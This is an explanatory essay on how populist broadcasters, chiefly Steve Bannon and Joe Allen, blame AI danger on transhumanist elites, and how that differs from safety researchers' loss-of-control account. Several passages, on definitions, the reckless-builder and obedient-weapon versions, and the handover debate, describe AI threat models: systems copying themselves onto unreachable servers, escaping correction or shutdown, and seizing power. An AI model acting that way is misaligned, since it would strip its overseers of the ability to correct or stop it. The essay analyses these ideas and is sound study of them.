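# Populist Broadcasters, Transhumanist Elites and the Risk of Losing Control of AI

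## What does it mean to blame AI danger on its builders?

Populist broadcasters on the American right often describe artificial intelligence as the project of a small, wealthy group in Silicon Valley that wants to leave ordinary humanity behind. The best known of them is Steve Bannon, chief strategist of Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign and now host of the podcast War Room. Many AI safety researchers also warn of catastrophe, but they worry that advanced AI systems might escape their builders' control. A listener can easily mistake one warning for the other.

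In a statement quoted by Salon in June 2025, Bannon blamed the danger of AI on the people building it. He told his audience that AI would bring "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history", and he likened the heads of the leading AI companies to the four horsemen of the apocalypse. He said that "the most irresponsible people" were doing the work for money, for power and for "their own efforts for eternal life", the last because they did not believe in the tenets of the Judeo-Christian West. He concluded that "it must be stopped".

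Bannon tells his listeners who is building AI, why, and how much it will change things, but not how it will cause harm. The builders might lose control of AI, in which case everyone would suffer, including them. Or they might keep control and gain money and centuries of extra life while everyone else suffers. Replacing the builders with nicer people may be the whole solution to the second danger, but it may not help much with the first.

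Blame also has political effects, whether or not it is correct. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the true cause of corporate layoffs matters less than "who or what the public comes to regard as responsible".

### The vocabulary

Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, the interviewer called Bannon a self-described populist and asked what it meant that a Harvard audience had just given him several standing ovations. Bannon counted most of the audience among the people rather than the elite, answering that they surely came from "middle-class families with middle-class values".

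Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. A transhumanist might favour a brain implant that gives a healthy person a far better memory. Some versions welcome merging with machines. In the transhumanist-elite frame, AI danger is the project of a small group of powerful people who want to transcend or replace humanity.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A single system that far outdid the best scientists, generals and salesmen at their own jobs would be a good candidate, but a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays.

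Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, gives an example of how this goes wrong. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fit its training but was not the one the researchers intended.

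An AI system can be aligned with bad aims, as when it hunts down dissidents exactly as a dictator wishes. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows alignment with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and the dictator's system is misaligned in the last sense. The narrower sense, alignment with whoever controls the system, is more useful for judging broadcasters' claims because it separates whether a system does what its controller intends from whether those intentions are good.

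Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the wishes of everyone responsible for them and those people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system might copy itself onto servers its developers cannot reach and keep working there. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a similar definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some think it implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction.

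The word "everyone" matters in that definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that control is relative, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it. If a company's AI does exactly what its chief executive wants and the public has no say, the public may well have lost control under the broad definition. Under the stricter one, control has not been lost, because the chief executive still has it.

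Bannon has also applied the phrase "out of control" to the people building AI. "These people are out of control," he said of the AI industry on War Room in November 2025, according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025). Searching War Room transcripts for the phrase would therefore show very little about what Bannon thinks AI systems might do.

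Two more terms cover harm that people do through machines that obey them. Misuse is harm people do with an AI system that does what they want. For example, a criminal might strip the safeguards from a downloadable model and have it write malware. Concentration of power means a small group gaining lasting dominance over others by controlling advanced AI. A president who replaced soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines that never do would be much closer to that kind of dominance.

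### Two accounts, side by side

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. The list comes from communication research. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, observed that frames typically perform these four functions, and illustrated them with American foreign news during the cold war. Reporters picked out a civil war as the problem and communist rebels as the cause. The moral judgement was atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. (Bannon's complaint about people who reject the Judeo-Christian West has a familiar ring.)

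The same four functions bring out where the safety researchers' account and the transhumanist-elite frame part company.

| Function | Loss-of-control account | Transhumanist-elite frame |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI systems act against everyone responsible for them, and nobody can stop them | A powerful few use AI to transcend or replace the rest of humanity |
| Cause | Developers do not know how to make very capable systems reliably do what they intend, and competition hurries them | The builders want eternal life, money and power |
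| Moral judgement | Building such systems without the means to control them is reckless, even for people who mean well | The builders are anti-human, and perhaps blasphemous |
| Remedy | Alignment research, testing and limits on deployment, or a halt, for all developers | Stop these people, or take AI out of their hands |

Real broadcasts cover the four functions less evenly than the table does. Entman allowed that a particular text may leave some of them out, and Bannon's June statement is a good example. It contains plenty about cause and moral judgement, but only four words of remedy and little description of the problem beyond the size of the coming change. Bannon probably did not intend the religious part of the judgement as a figure of speech. Joe Allen, who writes about transhumanism, told Salon that Bannon was speaking almost literally when he called transhumanism a blasphemy, though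 not when he spoke of the four horsemen.

What a frame leaves out can guide an audience as much as what it includes. Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme was chosen by 72 percent of people when they were told it would save 200, but by 22 percent when they were told 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

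The comparison with AI is limited, because Kahneman and Tversky described one set of facts in two ways, whereas the two accounts in the table can differ on the factual question of whether the machines would obey. An audience that hears only about wicked builders may therefore miss a factual claim that rewording cannot supply.

Criticism of AI's builders can still be relevant to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such a scenario: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to cause harm. The last of these is a human decision. Companies under competitive pressure may skimp on safeguards, and vain or greedy executives may skimp more. The builders' character can therefore affect the risk of losing control, though whether it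 accounts for all of that risk is another question.

### The reckless builder and the obedient weapon

The transhumanist-elite frame comes in two versions, which broadcasters seldom bother to separate.

In the reckless-builder version, people who want eternal life, money or power are making something nobody can control. These motives lead them to take the risk, but the catastrophe happens because the machine doesn't follow their instructions. Someone who holds this version can agree with safety researchers about nearly everything while also having a low opinion of the people in charge.

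In the obedient-weapon version, the machine does what its owners tell it to do, and the owners are the whole danger. Only this version makes alignment irrelevant as a remedy, because it assumes the machine is already aligned in the narrow sense that it always obeys. Every advance in alignment research makes such a weapon more dependable. The remaining risks are misuse and concentration of power.

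Bannon alleges that AI's builders hope it will save them from death, but that motive does not settle which version he holds. People with that hope presumably want AI that works for them, since a superintelligence with other plans would be unlikely to make them immortal. So the builders must expect to stay in control. They may be right and have AI as their weapon, or they may be recklessly fooling themselves.

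The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they think less human control would be good. A transhumanist who wanted machines to succeed humanity might do this. This case falls between the other two. The AI would be outside anyone's control, as in the reckless-builder version, but because of a wicked choice that a builder who did not want that outcome could decline to make. So a broadcaster can talk vividly about machines ruling over mankind and still believe that decent people at the top would end the danger.

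The two versions are also compatible as predictions. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about small groups seizing power with AI, argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. If that is right, someone who plots to seize power with AI may recklessly lose control of it instead.

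Plenty of people who work on AI think of it as a tool, so it would be unfair to treat the idea of an obedient machine as a populist fancy. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". About 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35 percent agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Safety researchers rejected the second claim much more firmly than other academics did, with average agreement of 1.29 against 2.93 on a five-point scale. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship.

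In Field's sample, though, the experts who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. The obedient-weapon version combines the tool view with extreme alarm. A belief about the builders' motives makes that combination possible, and none of the nine statements Field put to his experts concerned motives.

### Four checks

Since broadcasters do not announce which version they hold, one has to work it out from what they say. Four questions help.

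1. Does the speaker say that AI systems may act against their builders?
2. Does the speaker say that the builders lack the means to control them?
3. Does the remedy bind every builder, including ones the speaker likes?
4. Would the danger remain if the speaker's own allies were building the AI?

The last question is the trusted-builder test, which applies to remedies as well as dangers. One can test a proposed rule by considering whether the speaker would still want it if the speaker's friends had to obey it.

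More than one question is needed. A speaker who describes machines turning on their makers may be thinking of deliberate sabotage, which trusted builders would not commit. That speaker passes the check on escape but fails the trusted-builder test. The check on means covers a different case. A speaker can say that a machine might disobey and still think any competent engineer could prevent it, whereas safety researchers claim that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

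The remedies speakers propose are useful evidence because they commit the speakers to something. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to have AI vetted before release. Checking this remedy means finding out whether the vetting rule would bind every company alike, or whether it could be used to punish some companies and approve others with little scrutiny.

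In his paper, Entman also cautioned researchers against seizing on "fugitive components" of a message and reading them against its dominant meaning. Anyone who applies such checks should therefore give some weight to how prominent a claim is and how often it is repeated. A stray remark about runaway machines in an hour about godless billionaires should not count as a loss-of-control account. If the same host warns about runaway machines every week, though, one angry hour about billionaires should not cancel that warning.

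Bannon's June statement contains little that the checks can be applied to. It contains nothing about AI systems acting against their builders. "Irresponsible" comes closest to a claim that the builders lack the means of control, but people can be irresponsible with things they fully control, such as cars. "It must be stopped" applies to everyone if "it" means the technology, but only to the horsemen if "it" means what these particular men are doing. On the trusted-builder test, the complaint that the "most irresponsible" people are building AI could imply that responsible people would do better, though Bannon neither says so nor rules it out.

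## Where did the story come from, and how much of it is true?

Alex Jones, who founded the conspiracy website Infowars, was telling a version of the story before Bannon, who claims that a wealthy few mean to use machines to outlive everyone else. In his 2007 film *Endgame*, Jones alleged that a global elite planned to kill most of humanity and use advanced technology to live forever. That plot only works if the technology does what the elite wants, so it is an early obedient-weapon story.

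During the pandemic, the World Economic Forum became a new villain in the story. In June 2020 the Forum, best known for its yearly gathering of politicians and executives in Davos, launched the Great Reset, a set of proposals for rebuilding economies after Covid-19. Its founder, Klaus Schwab, had already written a book about a "fourth industrial revolution" in which digital and biological technologies would fuse. Many people on the populist right concluded that a global elite had planned the pandemic, or was at least using it to bring in vaccine mandates, digital identity schemes and surveillance.

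War Room, then called War Room: Pandemic, took up the theme. Salvo's *Resist the Technocracy!*, a Christian magazine post probably from 2022, describes an episode in which Bannon discussed Schwab with the writer Joe Allen. Allen complained that Schwab saw Covid-19 as an "opportunity" to speed up the "convergence of the physical, digital and biological worlds". Schwab did talk like this, in public and at length, but conspiracy theorists added the claims of secrecy and malice.

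### Joe Allen and *Dark Aeon*

Allen joined Bannon's show in about 2021 and became its transhumanism editor. According to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*, he studied the cognitive science and evolution of religion at Boston University and toured the world as an arena rigger for concerts and cage fights. He told the podcast Hearts of Oak (2023) that Bannon had come across his article in The Federalist, a conservative magazine, about transhumanists who want to upload their souls to computers. One of Bannon's producers messaged him on Twitter, he went on the programme, and Bannon asked him to join that same day.

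In that interview Allen took more care over his villains than the Great Reset theorists did. He kept technocracy, meaning rule by experts through science and technology, apart from transhumanism, which he described as a kind of spiritual quest. Digital currencies and identity schemes belonged under technocracy. He said that Schwab was not talking about creating a digital dictatorship, and that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, another favourite target, kept warning against one. If a Satanist cabal ran the world, he joked, "at least they would have a plan". (He took less care over medicine, and described mRNA vaccines as a vast experiment on the human population.)

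His book *Dark Aeon* came out later in 2023. The publisher's description on Hoopla, a library lending service, quotes Allen's definition of transhumanism as "the great merger of humankind with the Machine." He thinks this merger began when billions of people took up smartphones and will progress to wiring human brains directly to AI systems. The description also mentions "cyborg billionaires like Elon Musk" and the visions of "globalists", so much of the Great Reset remains in the book's marketing.

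Allen defines transhumanism much more broadly than usual. The word normally refers to a view that most phone users don't hold. If it refers instead to a process that includes using a phone, nearly everyone takes part, and a small elite can't be the whole problem.

That may explain the book's best-known phrase, "good people constructing a digital abomination", which the description calls a paradox. The phrase doesn't fit a story about wicked builders. If good people can construct an abomination, putting good people in charge is no remedy, so Allen seems to pass the trusted-builder test. But he may not mean a machine that escapes control. A machine could work perfectly, under the control of kind and sensible people, and still be an abomination to someone who thinks humans should never have joined themselves to it.

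Allen gave his view of runaway AI in the Hearts of Oak interview, a few months before the book appeared. He had clearly read the people who worry about it, and he explained the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In their account, a company or army builds a system large and fast enough to set off an "intelligence explosion". The resulting superintelligence does not share human values, or sees no need for humans to exist. It takes over power grids, weapons or biological laboratories, or gains control of people who can use them, and kills some or all of humanity.

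Allen compared these warnings to early warnings about the atom bomb and thought it very important to listen to them. But he also thought they drew attention away from a more immediate danger, the use of AI for "social control, for indoctrination and for mass surveillance". Earlier in the interview he had called killer AI a "diversion" from such dangers. In 2023 he treated loss of control as a real possibility but ranked it well below misuse and concentration of power.

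Allen had another reason not to rest his case on the claim that AI could escape human control. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a "singularity" in 2045, which Allen described as the point where technology makes all the decisions and humans have no control over it. Allen saw an "implicit totalitarianism" in this, though he did not accuse Kurzweil and his followers of trying to control everyone. He feared that even if the singularity never comes, belief in it will produce a "techno-religion" whose social effects matter more than anything the machines can do. Someone who accepts this argument can oppose the whole enterprise without deciding whether AI could escape.

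### The break with Elon Musk

Musk runs Tesla, founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and owns a large AI developer, xAI, which made him a difficult ally for a programme with a transhumanism editor. Salvo describes War Room broadcasts in which Allen called Musk a Trojan Tesla with an army of robots hiding inside. In 2023 Allen told Hearts of Oak that Musk was "everything but an open transhumanist". He thought Musk had won over the right by being cool, funny and "anti-woke". He appreciated that, but cared more about Musk's long-term vision than about any short-term favours.

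Bannon broke with Musk over immigration around New Year 2025. Musk had vowed to "go to war" for H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners, and Bannon called him "evil". Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, asked Bannon to explain. Bannon talked about visas, Musk's insults to Trump's supporters, and "techno-feudalism", his name for how Silicon Valley's oligarchs would like to govern. He did not bring up transhumanism. He also listed three things in Musk's favour, the first being that Musk "backed our play" in the 2024 election.

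The charge of transhumanism is therefore older than the quarrel and did not cause it. Losing Musk as an ally probably made the charge easier to press. There is also reason for some caution about Bannon's priorities, because if he believed that Musk was helping to end the human race, he might have been expected to say so.

Critics far from the populist right tell a similar story about Silicon Valley. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of Adam Becker's book on the industry's hopes of immortality and limitless wealth, compares the industry's prophets to the alchemists who squandered a Holy Roman Emperor's money. The story has to be checked against what the people building AI have said, not dismissed because Jones and Bannon like it.

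### Merging, or being replaced

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has supplied the most quoted text. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post of 2017, argued that superhuman AI will arrive unless humans destroy themselves first. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, he reasoned, so humans and machines had better become "one team". A merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

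Altman's post is a forecast, and he hoped to avoid the bootloader outcome. The post ends with a call for worldwide coordination that reads more like a warning. But it is certainly transhumanist, and Altman thought the process "probably cannot be stopped".

Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* goes further and treats the merge itself as human extinction. Whether that is fair depends on what merging involves. Altman wrote that it could mean electrodes in the brain or simply becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", which would not make humans extinct. He also wrote that humans would be the first species to "design our own descendants", which better supports Truthdig's claim.

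Altman has kept the idea but now presents it more mildly. TechRadar quotes a later post in which he wrote that "the merge happens slowly". The Nation (2026) contrasts the 2017 post with a May 2026 tweet in which he said OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". The two are easier to reconcile than the magazine suggests, since he didn't want humans replaced in 2017 either. He does have a stake in the merge, though. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan*, a hostile 2026 blog essay, OpenAI led an investment in Altman's own brain-computer company, Merge Labs, in January 2026.

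Musk's best-known remark is a warning he gave in a public talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014: "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He then mocked the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. This is the reckless-builder version of the story, and Musk later became a builder himself. A few months before the talk, he had tweeted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was increasingly probable.

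Musk now sounds more cheerful about it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and concludes that he seems to have made peace with the possibility of human extinction. That may be right, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that he still backs brain technology meant to preserve an advantage for humans, even though he expects superintelligence to leave them "like pet Labradors". He is mostly making a forecast, though he partly approves of what he predicts.

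The remark closest to wanting AI to replace humans comes from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and is known mainly through Musk. Musk repeated it under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. According to his testimony, reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. When Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species.

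Musk has a stake in this story. Fortune (2026) noted that he based his entire account of OpenAI on this one insult, which casts him as the founder who cared about humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the anecdote "oft-told". It also reports that he told the jury AI must be kept away from anyone trying to make money on it, and later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. But the physicist Max Tegmark heard Musk and Page argue at a party, and his 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes Page making the same accusation. Page probably did say something of the kind, but accepting human extinction in a late-night argument is very different from working towards it, and Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019.

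Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, got into trouble for hesitating over whether he wanted humanity to survive. In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. The Nation (2025) reprints the exchange, in which Thiel said "Uh", and then that he didn't know, and Douthat remarked on the long hesitation. When Douthat asked outright whether the human race should survive, Thiel said "Yes", adding that he would also like "to radically solve these problems". He then talked about overcoming death.

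People who quote the hesitation often leave out the "Yes". The full exchange suggests that Thiel wants humans to survive in a much altered form, which is transhumanism but not a wish to replace anyone with machines. Thiel also does not fit Bannon's claim that the builders want eternal life because they have rejected the Judeo-Christian West, since he connects his own hopes to the Christian promise of eternal life. Allen told Hearts of Oak that Thiel was "explicitly religious in his outlook" and had argued in a Christian magazine for going forward to the City of God, since nobody can go back to Eden. Allen, who also appeals to Christianity, considers this a gross perversion of it.

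### Handing over the decisions

In November 2026 a public row broke out over a different idea, known as handover, in which humans survive but let AI decide the direction of their civilisation. Mills reported that a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described to her a consensus "among some employees" that humanity would hand over authority, and in many cases should. She also cited an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

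Much of the article concerned Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a February interview, he had said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when decisions are life-critical. In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quoted him saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

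Rival executives had already been attacking the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also told a New York Times conference that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea".

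Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, but Axios stood by its story. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reported that he too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view on letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software by itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

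Amodei's distinction is sensible, since a passenger in a driverless car hands over some decisions but keeps his free will. But it doesn't answer everything in the original report, because an AI that distributes a society's resources is doing something very like governing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks.

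People who follow Anthropic closely disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with his public record and called the Axios framing uncharitable at best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Anthropic and its critics also had commercial reasons to speak up, since the company had gone public the week before and the critics were its competitors.

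The dispute bears on loss of control. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. If the people who gave the AI power were wrong about its alignment, they would already have removed the controls they needed to correct it.

### One plan, or many?

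Some people in the industry do hold the views that Bannon attributes to all of it. Teslo describes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis arguing that "man evolved to mine the silicon". Teslo has also overheard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She doesn't think this view is common, and writes that most people there want humanity to survive.

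Support for handover is more widespread. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community favours it, with a higher share inside the companies. The estimate is best treated as an impression, as Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote her essay.

Many of those who expect a handover don't want one. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. He said his greatest fear was that everyone would die. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover the "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share it because they think a handover is inevitable,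 not because they think it would be good. He later published the argument as his personal view in *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

Ball's views count against the idea that the industry has one ideology. He rejects handover, yet in an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *Humanity's Next Leap*, he predicted an "accelerated fusion of man and machine", which he wanted because he found it hard to see how humans would otherwise keep their grasp on the world. For Ball, merging with machines is a way to avoid being ruled by them. A broadcaster who treats merging, handover and extinction as one anti-human creed is combining positions that people hold in opposition to each other.

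The builders also do not behave like people with a shared plan. Musk says he helped found OpenAI because Page's attitude appalled him. He later sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that the researchers Jan Leike (Anthropic) and Boaz Barak (OpenAI) both reject handover. He sums up the situation as "The Plan is No Plan", since he thinks most company leaders know that handover is a bad solution but have nothing better.

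Builders who wanted humanity gone would also have little reason to keep warning about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10 percent and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Some readers took this as marketing ahead of the share sale, but the article points out that influential figures in AI have been giving similar odds for years. Many builders probably mean their warnings, even though they have continued to build AI.

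That last fact is the part of the populist complaint that holds up best, and it doesn't depend on AI's builders being transhumanists. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that Amodei praises democratic control of AI although no public ever voted to build it. In Lovely's view, companies ask people how they would adjust AI but never whether it should exist.

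Competition is a less dramatic explanation than ideology for why AI developers carry on. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who said that organisations end up speeding the arrival of powerful AI "no matter what the original goal". If roon is right, a company run by people Bannon admires would come under the same pressure.

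## Do the broadcasters say that AI could escape its builders?

Some guests on populist programmes say outright that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Bannon and the other hosts talk readily about what AI's builders want, and sometimes about demons, but they rarely say that an AI might act against its builders or that the builders would be unable to stop it.

The broadcasts and interviews discussed here were chosen because they deal with AI, and most date from between September 2025 and May 2026. War Room alone airs for several hours every weekday, so a few episodes can show what its hosts have said, but not how often they say it. Measuring that would require a random sample of episodes and a reliable record of who was speaking in each.

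### War Room, 22 October 2025

Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Bannon had signed a petition to ban superintelligence. War Room had Max Tegmark as a guest on the day the petition appeared. Tegmark, the physicist who heard Musk and Page argue at a party, teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and leads the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the petition.

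Tegmark attacked "transhumanist craziness" and also said that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. These complaints are independent, because if everyone in Silicon Valley stopped hoping for eternal life, nobody would know any more about controlling a superintelligence.

"Nobody" also includes the companies Bannon detests, any company he might prefer, the American government and Tegmark himself. So Tegmark clearly thinks the builders lack the means of control, and he doesn't blame this on their being bad people. But this doesn't amount to predicting that the machine would turn on them. A superintelligence that nobody controlled might happen to do what people wanted, but they would have little reason to count on it.

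Bannon focused on greed and power. This is compatible with everything Tegmark said, since in the reckless-builder version the danger comes from greedy people building something nobody can control. But a listener with a low opinion of tech billionaires could easily have taken Tegmark's point about control as more proof that they are crazy, and missed that it applies to sane builders too.

An automatic transcript of the episode also mixes up the speakers. It attributes to Joe Allen much of what was said by another man, evidently Tegmark, whom the others called Max and who mentioned his MIT students. Anyone who trusted the labels would conclude that Allen, War Room's transhumanism editor, rather than a visiting physicist, had told the audience that superintelligence is beyond anyone's control. A researcher who used software to count such claims in War Room transcripts could make the same mistake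 hundreds of times.

Bannon deserves some credit for giving a large audience to a scientist who worries about losing control of AI. He probably wouldn't have done that if he wanted to keep the idea from his listeners. Still, hosts air many arguments that they don't make themselves.

Allen has similarly interviewed Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their argument starts from the intelligence explosion that Allen described in 2023. As the journalist and software entrepreneur Jon Stokes summarises it in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, the resulting superintelligence wipes out humanity, probably as a side effect of pursuing a goal that humans could not understand.

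This argument doesn't depend on the builders' character. The book's title makes no exception for trustworthy builders, since "anyone" includes them and "everyone" means they would die too. Soares's view is therefore about as far as a guest's can be from the version in which AI is an obedient weapon.

### Summoning the demon

Bannon gave Stokes a long interview in late December 2025, a few days after AmFest, the yearly conference of the conservative youth group Turning Point USA. He called AI "the central issue of our time" and the most important thing in the history of Homo sapiens. "We are summoning the demon," he said, "in a very primal way."

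The line about summoning the demon comes from a joke Musk made in 2014, and his point was that the man who summons the demon can't control it. Anyone who uses the phrase in that sense is warning about loss of control. Stokes reads Bannon this way, and writes that Bannon is "talking about the same threat" as Yudkowsky and Soares.

Bannon's quoted words only partly support the claim that AI could escape its builders. According to Stokes, Bannon sees the fundamental question as "Who controls the country?" Bannon offered two possible answers, the "tech bros" and the American people. Yudkowsky and Soares would add AI itself as a third, and would expect it to end up in control.

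Two of his other remarks come closer. "You can't unwind this," he told Stokes, and once people are down the path "it can't be reversed". Loss of control is frightening partly because nobody can correct it afterwards. But a new aristocracy with perfectly obedient machines might be just as hard to unwind, so his remarks fit that outcome too.

Bannon also cited a prediction by one of the tech oligarchs that within ten years AI will "make all the decisions". The next line is "Let's just hope it's good AI", and the article's punctuation leaves it unclear whether the oligarch or Bannon said this. Whoever said it was treating good AI as a matter of luck, and people who knew how to make AI good would not need to hope. This is the nearest Bannon came in the interview to saying that AI's builders lack the means to control it.

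He said more about blasphemy. He said the Holy Spirit makes people in the image and likeness of God, "and now this is man doing it". On that view, as with Allen's "digital abomination", making the thing is itself the offence, even if it stays under its builders' control.

Talk of demons may be about chatbots rather than superintelligence. Stokes also interviewed the conservative activist Rachel Bovard, who has called transhumanism a threat "straight from the pathetic boardrooms of hell". She worries that chatbots could corrupt their users, or serve as "portals" through which evil reaches them. She thinks the builders can't see this danger because they are materialists who don't believe in such things.

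Bovard says that the builders don't understand what they are making. But in her account the disobedient agent would be a literal demon, and better engineering would presumably not keep it out. She told Stokes she was "not a complete doomer on AI" and that she welcomes AI as a tool.

Stokes takes a side in this argument. He builds AI writing tools, does not believe in superintelligence, and compares the talk of demons to boys telling ghost stories round a campfire. Grouping Bannon with Yudkowsky lets him dismiss them both. But he heard the whole conversation, so he may have better evidence for his reading than the sentences he printed.

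Bannon was vaguer still in September 2025, when he gave the closing remarks at the National Conservatism Conference. *Excerpts on AI*, a collection of press reports, quotes him as saying that AI could have "tremendous upsides" before warning of "a downside that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". This implies that the builders don't understand the downside either, but it doesn't specifically address whether they can control their systems. The claim that nobody can articulate the danger is also odd, because Yudkowsky has been doing so for two decades.

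He was much more specific about the builders. On War Room on 6 November 2025, two weeks after Tegmark's visit, he called them "out of control". According to Media Matters, he then said "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything" and described them as "completely and totally incompetent" outside "a very narrow area of tech".

Bannon had exempted the builders' technical competence, which matters most for keeping an AI system under control, since that is mostly a technical problem. He was talking about whether it was wise to bet the economy on such people. Anyone arguing that the builders could lose control of AI would have to claim that they aren't competent enough in their own field.

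In May 2026, Axios summed up more than a year of Bannon's warnings to Trump's supporters as being about "possible job devastation". The reporter had just spoken to Bannon, so the summary is some evidence of which of his warnings people remember, though a short news item has to simplify.

### Jobs, war and hacking in 2026

Bannon and Allen appeared together on 27 January 2026 in an episode of Longview's *The Last Invention*, a podcast about the race to build machines that can think. According to the episode's description, Bannon called AI a turning point for the species and blamed "broligarch" elites who are pushing "techno-feudalism". He warned that the public was paying for secretive AI companies while losing "jobs, leverage and eventually autonomy".

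The feudal comparison suggests that the last of those losses is a loss of control to the broligarchs rather than to AI. A serf has little autonomy because his lord has so much, and on this description Bannon fears that the broligarchs will keep control while ordinary people lose it.

The same series had covered the other danger in November 2025, in an episode on "AI doomers" with Soares and Connor Leahy, another campaigner against the race to build superintelligence. They discussed the "black box" problem: engineers cannot inspect a trained AI system and see how it reaches its decisions. Bannon and Allen wanted to force AI companies to disclose what they hide from the public, but a company could do so and still be unable to explain its own model.

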